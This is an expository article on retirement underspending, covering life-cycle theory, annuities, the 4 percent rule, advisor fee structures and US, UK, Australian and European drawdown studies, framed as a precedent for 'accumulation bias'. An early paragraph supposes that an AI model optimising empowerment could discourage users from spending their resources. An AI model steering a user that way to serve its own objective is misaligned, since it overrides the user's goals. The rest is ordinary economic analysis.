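# Retirement underspending and asset-based financial advice as a precedent for accumulation bias

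## Saving, spending and paying for advice in retirement

Retirement underspending means spending less in old age than one's resources would safely allow, given one's goals, including any wish to leave money to others. Economists have long known that many retirees draw down their savings slowly, but they disagree about how much of this is a mistake. About a third of retirees use a professional investment adviser, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022). Advisers usually charge an asset-based fee, also called an assets under management (AUM) fee, which is a yearly percentage of the savings they manage.

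Suppose a woman retires with $1,000,000 and an advisor who charges 1 percent of it a year. She asks whether she can afford to take out $50,000 for a new kitchen and a long trip. The right answer depends on her health, her other income and what she hopes to leave her children. But if she withdraws the money, the advisor loses about $500 a year in fees for as long as it would otherwise have stayed in the account. The advisor may never think about this, but it raises the question of whether she can rely on someone whose pay depends on how much she keeps invested to help her spend it.

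Accumulation bias is a helper's tendency to favor holding resources over using them because the helper's success is measured by what the client holds. The term describes behavior, so a fee that rewards holding is a reason to suspect the bias but doesn't prove it. People who design AI assistants care about this bias because one candidate objective is empowerment, a formal measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Unspent money keeps many actions open, so an assistant that scores well by preserving its user's options might discourage the user from ever using them.

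### The life-cycle model

To judge whether a retiree spends too little, we need a measure of how much is enough. Economists usually use the life-cycle model, which Franco Modigliani and his graduate student Richard Brumberg developed in two papers in the early 1950s. Brumberg died young, and Modigliani could not bring himself to revise the second paper for a journal, so it stayed unpublished until 1980 (Deaton, 2005, *Franco Modigliani and the life-cycle theory of consumption*).

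The model assumes that people prefer a fairly even standard of living to having plenty at first and too little later. Their spending in any year should therefore depend on their lifetime resources and hardly at all on that year's pay. Because pay stops at retirement but living expenses continue, people save while they work and spend the savings afterwards. Economists call this spending of savings decumulation.

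In his Nobel lecture, *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, Modigliani restated what he called the "stripped down" version of the life-cycle model. Income is constant until retirement and zero afterward, and savings earn no interest. The person wants to consume the same amount every year and leaves no bequest. Someone who works for forty years and lives for ten more has to fund fifty years of consumption from forty years of pay, so they spend 80 percent of each year's pay and save the rest. Their wealth reaches eight years' pay at retirement, then falls by 0.8 of a year's pay annually until it reaches zero at death.

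If everyone in a country behaves this way and the economy does not grow, national wealth equals annual national income multiplied by half the number of years people spend in retirement. With a ten-year retirement, that is five years' income, which was close to early estimates for the United States. The result excited Modigliani because it meant that a country could hold a great deal of wealth even if nobody inherited any.

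In the simplest version of Modigliani and Brumberg's life-cycle theory, a retiree's wealth starts to fall as soon as work stops, and nothing is left at death. French, Jones and McGee (2023) write in *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* that this prediction "stands in sharp contrast with the data", since actual retirees draw down their wealth very slowly. The mismatch weakens the theory less than it might seem to, because Modigliani and Brumberg left out bequests and uncertainty to get a clean result, and they knew that either could leave people with money at death. The simple version is more useful as a benchmark than as a prediction. It shows how much a person with no reason to hold anything back would spend, and researchers can then ask what reasons real retirees have for holding money back.

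### A benchmark household

The same yardstick works for a household with investments if it accounts for interest. Suppose the household retires with $1,000,000 and plans for exactly 30 years. Its investments return 4 percent a year after inflation and its advisor charges 1 percent, so its savings grow at 3 percent. It withdraws money to spend at the start of each year, and it wants the same purchasing power every year with nothing left over. Any Social Security or pension income is additional.

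Write W for the starting wealth, C for the yearly withdrawal, r for the net return and n for the number of years. The withdrawals use up the savings exactly when their present value equals W:

W = C + C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is a geometric series. Summing it and solving for C gives the annuity formula for payments at the start of the year:

C = W × r / ((1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ))

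With W = $1,000,000, r = 0.03 and n = 30, C comes to $49,533, or about $49,500 a year in today's money. (Subtracting the fee from the return is a slight simplification. Charging the 1 percent on each year-end balance would lower the answer by some $240.)

The path of the balance is less obvious than the level of spending:

| Start of year | Balance before withdrawal | Withdrawal as a share of balance |
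|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 11 | $759,000 | 6.5% |
| 21 | $435,000 | 11.4% |
| 26 | $234,000 | 21.2% |
| 30 | $49,500 | 100% |

A household that follows the model exactly still has three-quarters of its savings after ten years. In the first year the balance falls by only about $21,000, because investment returns cover more than half of what the household spends. A large balance early in retirement is therefore weak evidence of underspending. The withdrawal rate, the share of savings the household withdraws each year to spend, is better evidence, and under the model it has to rise steeply with age. Someone who keeps withdrawing 5 percent of whatever remains will never spend all of their savings.

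### An unknown date of death

The benchmark household knows how long it will need the money, but real people don't. Someone who follows the $49,500 plan and dies after fifteen years leaves about $609,000 unspent, while someone who is alive in year 31 has nothing left. Spending less makes the money last longer but leaves more unspent if the person dies early.

An annuity, a contract that turns a lump sum into payments for life, eases the problem by pooling people. Suppose 100 retirees each put $10,000 into a common fund for a year at 3 percent, and two die during the year. If the fund pays only the survivors, 98 people share $1,030,000 and each gets about $10,510. Their return is 5.1 percent, compared with 3 percent from a bank deposit. In general, if a bond pays back R per dollar and the chance of dying within the year is q, a fairly priced annuity pays R/(1 − q) per dollar to those still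 living. The extra return grows with age because q rises.

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), the economist Menahem Yaari concluded that a person with no bequest motive (no wish to leave money at death) should put all of their savings into annuities. His proof made the strict assumptions that the date of death was the only uncertainty, that annuities were fairly priced, and that the satisfaction from each year's spending did not depend on spending in other years.

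Much of that is unnecessary, as Davidoff, Brown and Diamond showed in *Annuities and Individual Welfare* (2005). They first considered complete markets, in which a person can buy a payment for any future date and circumstance. In such markets, it is best to annuitize everything if the person has no bequest motive and annuities pay survivors more, after costs, than ordinary assets of the same risk. Anyone who holds a bond can replace it with an annuity that costs less and pays the same while they live. The swap frees some cash today and gives up only money that would have arrived after death, which is worth nothing to someone with no bequest motive. Real markets are incomplete, and annuitizing everything can be a mistake if, for example, a retiree wants to spend heavily in the first years but can buy only level annuities. In the cases they simulated, it was still best to annuitize most of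 one's wealth, even with spending plans that fit a level annuity badly.

Illness is harder to dismiss as a reason not to buy annuities. *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs* (Reichling and Smetters, 2015) models survival odds that change with a person's health. A disabling illness can bring nursing-home bills and shorten life at the same time, so the remaining annuity payments lose value just when the person most needs money. In the model, most households should own no annuities. An annuity still protects against the risk of a long life, as Yaari argued, but the result undercuts the practical advice to annuitize everything. Someone who keeps a large balance and buys no annuity may be missing easy gains, or may be insuring against a bad diagnosis in the only way available.

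### The 4 percent rule

Planners more often use a rule of thumb. The economist William Sharpe, another Nobel laureate, called spending one's savings the "nastiest, hardest problem in finance", a remark quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Bill Bengen Boosts the "4% rule" to 4.7%* (2025). Bengen, a financial planner who is now retired, published the best-known rule in 1994. He used historical returns on stocks and bonds to find a withdrawal rate at which savings would have lasted 30 years even in the worst case.

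Bengen's original rule was to withdraw 4 percent of savings in the first year and then raise the dollar amount with inflation each year, regardless of how markets perform. In his August 2025 book, *A Richer Retirement*, he raised the starting rate to 4.7 percent. A retiree with $1,000,000 would withdraw $47,000 in the first year instead of $40,000, according to Money's *The Popular 4% Rule for Retirees Just Got an Update*.

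The rule is a planning convention for avoiding ruin, not a theory of how much a person ought to enjoy. The benchmark's $49,500 is a different kind of figure because it assumes a steady return that no market provides. A withdrawal rate low enough to last through the worst period on record leaves money unspent in every better one. If returns matched the benchmark's steady 3 percent, a retiree who spent $40,000 a year would still have about $467,000 after 30 years, in today's dollars. At $47,000 a year, she would have about $124,000. So a client can follow the original rule exactly, with her advisor's full approval, and die with close to half of her starting wealth without having decided to.

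### How advisors charge

Someone has to turn these rules into advice, and in the United States there are several ways to charge for it. The commonest measure of how widespread each one is comes from the filings of firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The trade body for those firms publishes the shares for 2024 in the Investment Adviser Association's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025):

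| Type of charge | What the client pays | Firms offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-based fee | A yearly percentage of the assets under management | 95.5% |
| Fixed (flat) fee | A set amount for a given service | 45.2% |
| Performance fee | An extra charge when investments do well | 36.1% |
| Hourly fee | A rate for the advisor's time | 28.9% |
| Commission | A charge on buying or selling a product | 2.0% |
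| Subscription | A regular charge, often monthly | 1.1% |

Most firms offer several of these fee types, and only 17.4 percent charged by assets alone. Fixed and hourly fees often pay for a one-time job such as drawing up a financial plan, while the percentage fee pays for managing the portfolio year after year. Performance fees are charged mainly by private funds, and ordinary retirees seldom pay them.

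The tiny figure for commissions is misleading because the filings leave out brokers and insurance agents who are not also registered as advisers, and these people live on commissions. Shares of compensation give a better picture. *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025), from the research firm Cerulli, reports that asset-based fees made up 72.4 percent of financial advisors' compensation and commissions 23 percent. (The headline mistakenly presents a share of pay as a share of advisors.) Commissions are shrinking, and Cerulli expected them to fall to 16.6 percent of compensation by 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Most financial advisors compensated using fee-based models*.

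Advisors don't divide neatly by how they are paid. More than half of the representatives registered with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, are also registered as investment advisers (FINRA 2026), so the same person can earn a commission for selling a client an annuity and a percentage fee for managing the rest of her money.

The benchmark's 1 percent is close to what clients pay. The average asset-based fee has fallen from 1.05 to 0.96 percent, according to a survey covered in ThinkAdvisor's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% in 3 Years* (2026). The same survey put the average flat fee at $2,926 and the average subscription at $595 a month. The woman with $1,000,000 would pay roughly $9,600 a year under the percentage fee, or $7,100 under the subscription whether or not she paid for the kitchen, though the services may differ.

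Many in the industry think a fee based on a percentage of assets serves clients best. A commission pays the advisor for a transaction whether or not the client needed it. The Cerulli analysts told InsuranceNewsNet that an asset-based fee puts advisor and client "on the same side of the table", because both gain when the portfolio grows. This is a fair argument about investing, but it is much weaker when the client wants to spend the portfolio down.

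## How fast retirees draw down their savings

An advisor's incentive to keep money invested matters most if clients already spend too little of it. If most retirees spent their savings too quickly, the same incentive would help them. It is hard to measure how fast retirees spend their savings, because estimates depend on which retirees researchers follow, for how long, and what they count as wealth.

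Nearly all the American evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a national survey that has interviewed people over 50 every two years since 1992. Interviewers ask in detail about assets, debts and income. They return until the respondent dies, then ask the survivors about final expenses and the estate. The American figures below therefore describe overlapping sets of households, and they differ mainly because researchers divided the same data differently.

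### Balances after twenty years

The longest view comes from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, a research organization in Washington. EBRI's *Asset Decumulation Over Retirement and the Role of Guaranteed Income Streams* (2026) uses interviews from 1992 to 2022. It compares what households had in their first two years of retirement with what they had in years 21 and 22, by which time they were roughly in their mid-80s. It counts everything a household owns except the home, minus debts. The groups depend on starting assets in 2022 dollars, with the cut-offs given in BenefitsPRO's *Guaranteed income streams can help retirees preserve assets* (2026). The shares below come from the press release, EBRI (2026):

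| Starting assets | Fall in the group's median | Kept all or more | Kept at least 80% | Had less than half left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200,000 | 43% | 33% | 37% | 54% |
| $200,000 to $499,000 | 30% | 43% | 48% | 40% |
| $500,000 or more | 42% | 31% | 42% | 43% |

(The study's own summary gives 43 percent instead of 48 for the middle group, probably by mistake, since 43 percent is the share that kept everything. It also has 42 percent instead of 40 in the last column.)

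In the high-asset group, the median fall in wealth over two decades was 42 percent, but few households were close to that figure. At the end of the period, 42 percent of households still had at least four-fifths of their starting wealth, 43 percent had less than half, and only 15 percent were in between.

The low-asset group's median fell by 43 percent, and 54 percent of its households lost more than half of what they had. These figures are compatible because the first compares the group's median at the start and end, which may reflect different households, while the second is based on the change in each household's assets. The group's starting median was only $34,089, so a household that kept all of it may have been keeping little more than an emergency fund.

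An earlier study from the same institute suggested that wealthy retirees were far more reluctant to spend. *Asset Decumulation or Asset Preservation?* (Banerjee 2018) used HRS interviews up to 2014 to follow people for 17 or 18 years. At the median, households that began with at least $500,000 had spent down only 11.8 percent of their savings, compared with 27.2 percent for those that began with $200,000 to $500,000 and about a quarter for those that began with less. About a third of all the retirees had more than when they started. The richest group's median fell from $857,450 to $763,900, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Slower Spending in Retirement Has Implications for Retirement Products, Education*.

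The richest households' wealth fell by 11.8 percent in the earlier study and 42 percent in the newer one. The newer study runs four years further, into ages when people are more likely to lose a spouse or need expensive care, and EBRI presents this as the main gain from the update. But four more years are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The richest households would have had to fall from 88 percent of their starting wealth in year 18 to 58 percent in year 22, losing a third of what remained, yet EBRI describes their decline as smoother than that of the low-asset group.

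Two other changes probably contributed. The older study's $500,000 cutoff is in 2015 dollars and the newer one's is in 2022 dollars. Prices rose by nearly a quarter in between, so the newer high-asset group includes households that Banerjee would have put in the middle group. Also, only people who retired by about 1997 could have reached year 17 or 18 by 2014. The later data add people who retired up to about 2001, some with balances raised by the stock boom that ended in 2000. It's unclear how much each change matters, but the 11.8 percent figure looks like a poor guide to what wealthy retirees do over a whole retirement.

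In *Asset decumulation in retirement*, Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch (2025) measured changes in wealth from age 65 instead of from retirement. They took people who turned 65 between 1995 and 2008 and followed them for 12 years. Their measure of wealth covers retirement accounts, brokerage accounts, bank deposits, second homes, businesses and cars, less any debt other than a mortgage. After 12 years, the median person had about 68 percent of their age-65 wealth, and nearly 40 percent of people had more than they started with.

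The web page for this study, the TIAA Institute's *Asset decumulation in retirement* (2025), gives both figures for age 72, which must be wrong because 12 years after 65 is 77. The 72 may come from a marker in the study's graph for the age at which required minimum distributions (RMDs) began. RMDs are the yearly withdrawals that US law requires older people to take from most tax-deferred retirement accounts.

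### Comparison with the benchmark household

The benchmark household, which spreads its $1,000,000 evenly over 30 years, gives a way to tell whether these balances are falling slowly. Here is what it would have left after the same stretches of time:

| Study and period | Share kept | Share the benchmark household keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bavafa and colleagues, 12 years after age 65 | 68% | 70% |
| Banerjee, to years 17–18 (low, middle, high assets) | 76%, 73%, 88% | 57% |
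| EBRI, to years 21–22 (low, middle, high assets) | 57%, 70%, 58% | 42% |

At 77, the median American is almost exactly where the life-cycle model would put someone who retired at 65 and planned to live to 95. Someone planning for 25 years instead of 30 would have 61 percent left, so by that standard the median person is a little cautious, but this is hardly a puzzle. (If the 68 percent really had applied at age 72, the median person would have been spending *faster* than the benchmark household, which still has 84 percent after seven years.)

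The gap between real retirees and the benchmark household opens later. By years 21 and 22, the middle group in EBRI's data still holds 70 percent of its starting median, while the benchmark household is down to 42 percent. The low and high groups are closer to the benchmark but still well above it. One explanation is that the benchmark household's withdrawal rate climbs steeply with age, while real retirees may let their balance shrink at much the same rate throughout. A balance that falls to 68 percent after 12 years and keeps falling at that rate would be at 53 percent after 20, close to what the low and high groups kept. The two studies use different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that underspending is more likely to appear after about age 80.

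### Wealth after 75

French and colleagues followed HRS households from 1996, when they were 71 to 76 years old, until 2014, and ranked them by their income from Social Security, pensions and annuities. That income is a fair stand-in for what people earned over their working lives, and it doesn't change when they spend their savings.

Among single people, the top third had median wealth of about $200,000 at age 75, in 2014 dollars, and still held substantial wealth well into their 90s. The middle third spent some of their savings, and the bottom third had almost nothing at any age. Couples followed a similar pattern but were richer, with median wealth of about $300,000 in the top third and over $70,000 in the bottom third early on. By contrast, the benchmark household would have spent all its savings by 95 if it retired at 65.

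These figures include the home. US retirees hold 46 percent of their wealth in housing on average, and they are slower to part with it than with any other asset. When Bavafa and colleagues added housing to their measure, the share of wealth that the median person kept after 12 years rose from 68 percent to nearly 85 percent. Much of the slow drawdown in studies of total wealth therefore comes from people staying in their houses. The figures without housing are more relevant to advisors and their fees, because advisors usually can't charge a percentage of the value of a client's home.

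### What the balances can hide

Richer people tend to live longer, and this alone can make a generation look thrifty. If ten people have $50,000 each and ten have $400,000 each, their average savings are $225,000. Suppose they all spend a fifth of their savings over 15 years, and three of the poorer ten and seven of the richer ten are still alive at the end. The survivors then have $236,000 on average, more than the original group had, even though each of them has spent part of their savings.

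Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing people with others of similar income, as French and colleagues did. They concluded that the puzzle remains however one deals with mortality. Another approach is to follow the same individuals throughout, but this excludes anyone who dies or stops answering the survey. Crawford (2018), in *The use of financial wealth in retirement*, faced this problem with a similar survey in England. Only 34 percent of the original members born between 1930 and 1934 took part in all seven rounds over 12 years, and only 14 percent of those born between 1920 and 1924. When she compared people who later dropped out with those who stayed, the dropouts had been poorer and had been running down their savings faster. She also noted that a sample of survivors is the right one for some purposes, such as studying how people who live to 85 behaved in their early 70s.

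Studies of drawdown can also leave out households that run out of money. Siliciano and Wettstein (2021), in *Can the Drawdown Patterns of Earlier Cohorts Help Predict Boomers' Behavior?*, measured drawdown as the change in the logarithm of wealth. Zero has no logarithm, so they kept only households with some savings both at retirement and at 70, which excluded any that had spent everything by 70. Among the households that remained, median starting wealth was about $220,000, and the median household had drawn down only about $10,000 by 70.

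Investment returns cause a bigger problem, because surveys of wealth record the balance and not what came out of it. Suppose the benchmark household withdraws its $49,500 a year for 12 years, or nearly $600,000 in total. Its balance at the end depends heavily on the market:

| Yearly return after fees and inflation | Share of the starting balance left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 3% | 70% |
| 6% | 113% |

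With a 6 percent return, Bavafa and colleagues would count this household among the "accumulators", people whose wealth grew by more than 5 percent. Yet it lived exactly as well as it would have with no return. So not all of the 40 percent of people who had more at 77 than at 65 were refusing to spend. Some probably had good market returns, an inheritance or a job they hadn't left yet. Under the life-cycle model, a household with unexpectedly high returns should raise its spending, but failing to do so is different from living on bread and soup while its savings grow.

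Estimates of how fast people draw down their wealth also depend on the choice of average. In the richest quarter of their sample, Bavafa and colleagues found that the median person kept 71 percent after 12 years, but the mean decline was 54 percent. In the next quarter down, the median person kept 67 percent and the mean decline was 76 percent. In the quarter below that, the figures were 55 and 95 percent. The means come from a regression on (roughly) the logarithm of wealth, which gives enormous weight to people who lose nearly everything. If one person's $100,000 grows to $150,000 and another's shrinks to $1,000, their ordinary average falls by about a quarter, while an average based on logarithms falls by 88 percent. The median wouldn't change if the people at the bottom lost their last few thousand dollars, so the 71 percent figure doesn't show how badly some of these fairly wealthy people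 did.

Deaths within a couple, by contrast, make drawdown look faster than it is. While both spouses are alive, couples run down their wealth at least as slowly as single people do. When one spouse dies, the household's wealth often drops sharply. Some of the money goes on medical and other final expenses, but French and colleagues report that most of the drop is money left to people other than the surviving spouse. About 31 percent of couples pass on wealth this way at the first death, and those who do leave an average of $248,000. Money left to children, for example, appears in the data as drawdown even though nobody in the household spent it. In England, Crawford found that becoming widowed was associated with a fall in savings about 19 percentage points larger over six years.

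### Evidence from other countries

Crawford measured savings and investments minus debts, leaving out pensions and property. Between 2002–03 and 2014–15, the median fell by 14 percent for people who aged from about 69 to 81, by 13 percent for those aging from 74 to 86, and by 1 percent for those aging from 79 to 91. She estimated that this wealth falls by 1.8 percent a year, with a margin of error running from a 3.7 percent fall to a slight rise. On her central estimate, it falls by 31 percent between ages 70 and 90. Remaining life expectancy falls by about 75 percent between those ages, so the typical person has more money per remaining year of expected life at 90 than at 70.

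An update using data up to 2021–23 produced similar results. Boileau, Cribb and Emmerson (2025), in *Individuals' challenges managing pensions through retirement*, found that median financial wealth fell by 13 percent between ages 75 and 89 for people born in the early 1930s, and by 5 percent between 66 and 79 for people born in the early 1940s.

They also had something that the American studies above lack, which is data from the financial regulator on the withdrawals themselves. This gets around the problem of investment returns. In 2023–24, British savers were making regular withdrawals from about 124,000 pension pots worth at least £250,000. Their withdrawal rates varied a great deal:

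| Yearly withdrawal rate | Share of large pots |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | 26% |
| 2% to just under 4% | 30% |
| 4% to just under 8% | 32% |
| 8% or more | 12% |

More than half of these savers were withdrawing less than the 4 percent rule would have allowed them in their first year. Someone who instead starts at 8 percent and raises withdrawals with inflation can expect to run out in about 15 years. However, a retiree who barely touches one pot may be living off another. British pensions also passed to heirs free of inheritance tax at the time, which gave people a good reason to spend other money first. But people spend other financial wealth slowly too, even though it has no such tax break, so tax is unlikely to be the full explanation.

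Australian employers must pay into individual retirement accounts known as superannuation, or "super". The government's Retirement Income Review (2021) concluded that most people leave the greater part of the wealth they have at retirement to their heirs. Many withdraw only the legal minimum from their super. The review's target was a retirement income worth 65 to 75 percent of income while working. It calculated that if future retirees also withdrew only the minimum, people in the upper half of the income distribution would fall short of this target even after a planned rise in compulsory contributions from 9.5 to 12 percent of pay. Most people would reach it with contributions left at 9.5 percent if they used their savings more efficiently.

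*In fact, most people have no super when they die*, an article in the Australian investment newsletter Firstlinks, disputes the review's account of how people behave. It argues that there is little or no evidence that the typical Australian dies with about as much financial wealth as they had at retirement. One of the review's supporting figures, quoted in another Firstlinks article, is that members of a single large fund left 90 percent of their retirement balance when they died. That figure is open to the objection that people who emptied and closed their accounts were no longer members, so they couldn't bring the average down. The review's claim that many people take only the minimum doesn't depend on this figure and is safer to rely on.

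The pattern seems, if anything, stronger elsewhere in Europe. In *Do the Retired Elderly in Europe Decumulate Their Wealth?*, Horioka and Ventura (2024) found that fewer than half of retired older people in many countries were drawing down their wealth. On average, their wealth grew by 6.6 percent over three years.

### Who holds on and who runs out

Slow drawdown is common but far from universal, and most of the unspent money belongs to better-off households. According to French and colleagues, about 41 percent of American households leave nothing when the last member dies. The rest leave $335,000 on average, and the top 5 percent of households leave more than $1 million.

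It is less certain whether richer people also spend a smaller *share* of what they have. French and colleagues think so, and the median figures from Bavafa and colleagues point the same way. But in EBRI's newer data the middle group held on to the most, and the richest group's median fell about as much as the poorest's. In England, Crawford estimated that the wealthier half draw down 39 percent between ages 70 and 90, while the poorer half draw down only 13 percent. That makes sense if the poorer half have only a few thousand pounds and need to keep it for emergencies such as a broken boiler. Slow spending makes much sense as "underspending" only when a household has plenty, not when it has almost nothing to spare.

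People who understand finance better tend to draw down their wealth more slowly. Bavafa and colleagues compared people who correctly answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification with people who didn't. Over 12 years, median wealth fell by 23 percent among those who got all three right and by 45 percent among the others. The first group was richer, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among people in the same wealth quartile, those who got all three right were still 12 percentage points more likely to increase their wealth. This counts against the idea that slow spending is mainly a result of confusion. However, people who know more about finance may also earn better returns, which would raise their balances even if they spent just as much.

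The retirees in these studies were also unusually likely to have traditional pensions, which pay an income for life. In Siliciano and Wettstein's sample, 73 percent of households had one, and those households drew down their savings more slowly. Banerjee found a median fall of 4 percent for people with pensions and 34 percent for people without. The gap was widest among the low-asset households in EBRI's newer study, whose median assets fell by 29 percent if anyone in the household had a pension and by 89 percent otherwise. Younger Americans are much less likely to have these pensions, so today's retirees may well spend faster than the averages here suggest. Siliciano and Wettstein roughly estimate that recent retirees without a pension would exhaust their savings by about age 85 if they kept up their early pace.

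Advisors who charge a percentage fee need clients with a fair amount of money, so the high-asset group is the closest match for the woman with $1,000,000 who wants to replace her kitchen. After about 20 years, 31 percent of that group had at least as much as they started with, and some of them could surely have afforded a new kitchen. But 43 percent had less than half left, and an advisor would have been right to urge caution for some of those households.

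## Reasons to keep money in old age

A retiree who spends her savings slowly is making a mistake only if doing so doesn't serve her own aims. Economists suggest three main aims: paying for a long life and expensive care, leaving money to heirs, and staying in one's own home.

### A long life and expensive care

Precautionary saving means holding money against uncertain costs. For retirees, the biggest uncertainties are how long they will live and how much care they will need.

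According to *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018), about one in five Americans aged 65 will die before 75, and another one in five will live to at least 90. Some of this variation is predictable. An unhealthy 70-year-old man in the bottom fifth by income can expect to live six more years, while a healthy woman of the same age in the top fifth can expect 16. So richer people have a good reason to spend a smaller share of their wealth each year. But even the healthy woman doesn't know when she will die, and without Social Security or a pension, she would be unwise ever to let her savings reach zero.

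Care is the more expensive risk. Medicare, the public health insurance that covers nearly all Americans over 65, pays for only the first 20 days of a nursing-home stay and part of the cost of the next 80. Medicaid, the public program for people with little money, covers longer stays, but only for people who are poor or have already spent most of what they had. Among single people in the middle third by income, French and colleagues put average medical spending at roughly $6,000 a year at age 76 and $26,000 at age 100. (This includes what Medicaid pays, so people's own bills are lower.)

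Few people's out-of-pocket medical costs are close to the average. In any given year, the top 5 percent of spenders account for 49.1 percent of the total. Lifetime costs also vary widely. At 65, one person in ten faces future medical costs at least twice the average. Nursing homes are a large part of the risk. Lockwood cites estimates that 53 to 59 percent of 50-year-olds will live in one before they die, for about a year on average, and that a private room cost about $84,000 a year in 2010. In *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2015) found that out-of-pocket medical and death expenses come to about $20,000 in the year of death, compared with $6,000 of medical spending for people of similar age who survive.

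The benchmark household still has $435,000 of its $1,000,000 at the start of year 21, enough for about five years in a nursing home at the 2010 price. By year 26 it could afford less than three years, and by year 30 less than one. A wealthy household that follows the life-cycle model can therefore cover a long nursing-home stay early in retirement but not at the end, which may be why real retirees spend less than the model prescribes mostly after about 80.

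The same arithmetic applies to the woman who wants to spend $50,000 on a kitchen and a trip. If she left the money invested at the benchmark's 3 percent, it would grow to about $90,000 in 20 years, enough for roughly one year of nursing-home care at the 2010 price. Whether that is worth giving up the kitchen and the trip depends on what else she has. The extra year of care would add little to her protection if she had another $950,000, but it could be most of her protection if she had only another $100,000.

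Precaution should matter most to people of middling wealth, because the poor can expect Medicaid to pay for their care and the rich can pay for themselves. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), De Nardi, French and Jones fitted a model of saving to data on retired single people and concluded that, for many of them, the risk of living long and needing expensive care was a stronger reason to save than the wish to leave a bequest. They also found that Medicaid helped explain why the poorest had saved so little.

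### Money for heirs

On average, 80 percent of an estate goes to children and 15 percent to other relatives, according to French and colleagues. But people who leave estates didn't necessarily mean to. A woman who keeps $200,000 for a nursing home and then dies suddenly leaves that money to somebody, even if she never thought about her heirs. Economists call this an accidental bequest.

Better evidence comes from bequests that are unlikely to be accidental. For example, when the first spouse dies, nearly a third of couples leave money to someone other than the surviving spouse. French and colleagues consider these bequests almost certainly intentional, because the surviving spouse could have had the money instead.

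Singapore requires people to put part of their savings into an annuity, but lets them choose between a plan with higher payments and one that leaves more to their heirs. About 20 percent of the people Liu (2023) studied chose to leave more, accepting lower payments for the rest of their lives. Liu estimates that people with a bequest motive leave 8 to 18 percent more than people without one.

In *How large are bequest motives?*, Kværner studied 700,000 people around the time a health event lowered their life expectancy. They became more likely to give money to the next generation, and they gave more of it. Gifts and bequests were larger when parents were wealthier and diagnoses more severe, regardless of how much family care the illness required. This makes it unlikely that parents were simply paying their children to look after them.

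Most researchers model bequests as a luxury, meaning that people save for their heirs only once their own needs are secure. This would explain why many rich households keep so much of their wealth. It also means that even if few retirees want to leave money, that wish could account for a large share of the wealth retirees hold.

Most studies find that older people with and without children spend their savings at about the same rate, which is hard to explain if people save for their children. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007) concluded that many older households behave as if they had a bequest motive whether or not they have children, but conceded that their method could not distinguish this from other reasons for holding wealth, such as status. *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth* (2024) attributes about three-quarters of all wealth at age 85 in Norway to an apparent bequest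 motive, which is about equally strong in households with and without children.

Childless people may want to leave money to a niece or a charity, but a bequest motive this strong among them looks like a label for saving that the rest of the model doesn't explain. That saving could come from pride in a large balance or reluctance to see it fall.

### Staying in the house

On average, American retirees who own a home have 69 percent of their wealth in it. Many want to stay for sentimental reasons, or because they can adapt the house as they get frailer. Selling also means paying real estate agents, who typically charge 5 to 6 percent of the price, and the seller may owe capital gains tax that heirs could often avoid. Medicaid often doesn't count a home's value when assessing whether someone is poor enough to qualify, so a person who sells may lose benefits until the cash is gone.

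Owning a house need not slow spending much, because a reverse mortgage lets owners borrow against it and stay in it. The lender pays the owner now and collects when the house is sold. But as of 2011, only 2.1 percent of homeowners aged 65 and over had a reverse mortgage. Some people probably find these loans confusing, and others don't qualify. Still others may prefer to keep the house as a reserve or an inheritance, in which case the housing motive partly consists of the other two. Owners tend to run down their housing wealth after a serious illness or the death of a spouse, which suggests that many treat the house as insurance.

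Horioka and Ventura gave three main explanations for why older Europeans spend down their wealth slowly: homeowners' reluctance to sell or borrow against their homes, bequests, and generous public pensions (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, *The Elderly Keep Accumulating Assets*, 2023).

The wish to stay at home is a poor explanation for why people also hold on to their investments. If anything, it should lead them to keep less invested. A widow with a $400,000 house and no mortgage could sell it to pay for nearly five years in a nursing home at the 2010 price, so she needs a smaller reserve in the account her advisor manages, unless she is determined to leave the house to her daughter, in which case she needs a larger one.

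### Telling the motives apart

Suppose three widows each have $300,000. One is afraid of ending up in a nursing home, another wants her son to have the money, and the third has both in mind. Their account statements could be identical for twenty years. The third widow's savings can't be divided neatly between care and her son, because the same dollars will pay for her care if she needs it and go to her son if she doesn't.

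It is hard to tell from wealth alone whether retirees are keeping money to leave to their heirs or for other reasons. In their 2010 study, De Nardi, French and Jones could match the median wealth of retirees at different ages and incomes with a model that had no bequest motive. When they added one, they estimated that it was strong, especially among the richest, but their other estimates barely changed and the model fitted the wealth data about equally well. Researchers therefore look for behavior that the motives would affect differently.

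Lockwood compared how much retirees save with how much insurance they buy. Only about 10 percent of Americans aged 65 and over have long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar care, and about 5 percent of retirees buy life annuities. If middle-class retirees save purely out of caution, they must be very worried about care costs to save as much as they do, and people that worried should buy insurance. When Lockwood fitted a model without a bequest motive to single retirees' behavior, it could match their saving or their lack of insurance, but not both.

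Adding a bequest motive solved the problem. Someone who sets aside $150,000 for care and never needs it has gone without $150,000 of spending. If she cares about her heirs, the money still has value to her because they will inherit it, so she gives up less by keeping her own reserve and has less reason to buy insurance. Lockwood calls the money left over an incidental bequest. Her heirs affect how much she keeps even though she might never have saved for them alone.

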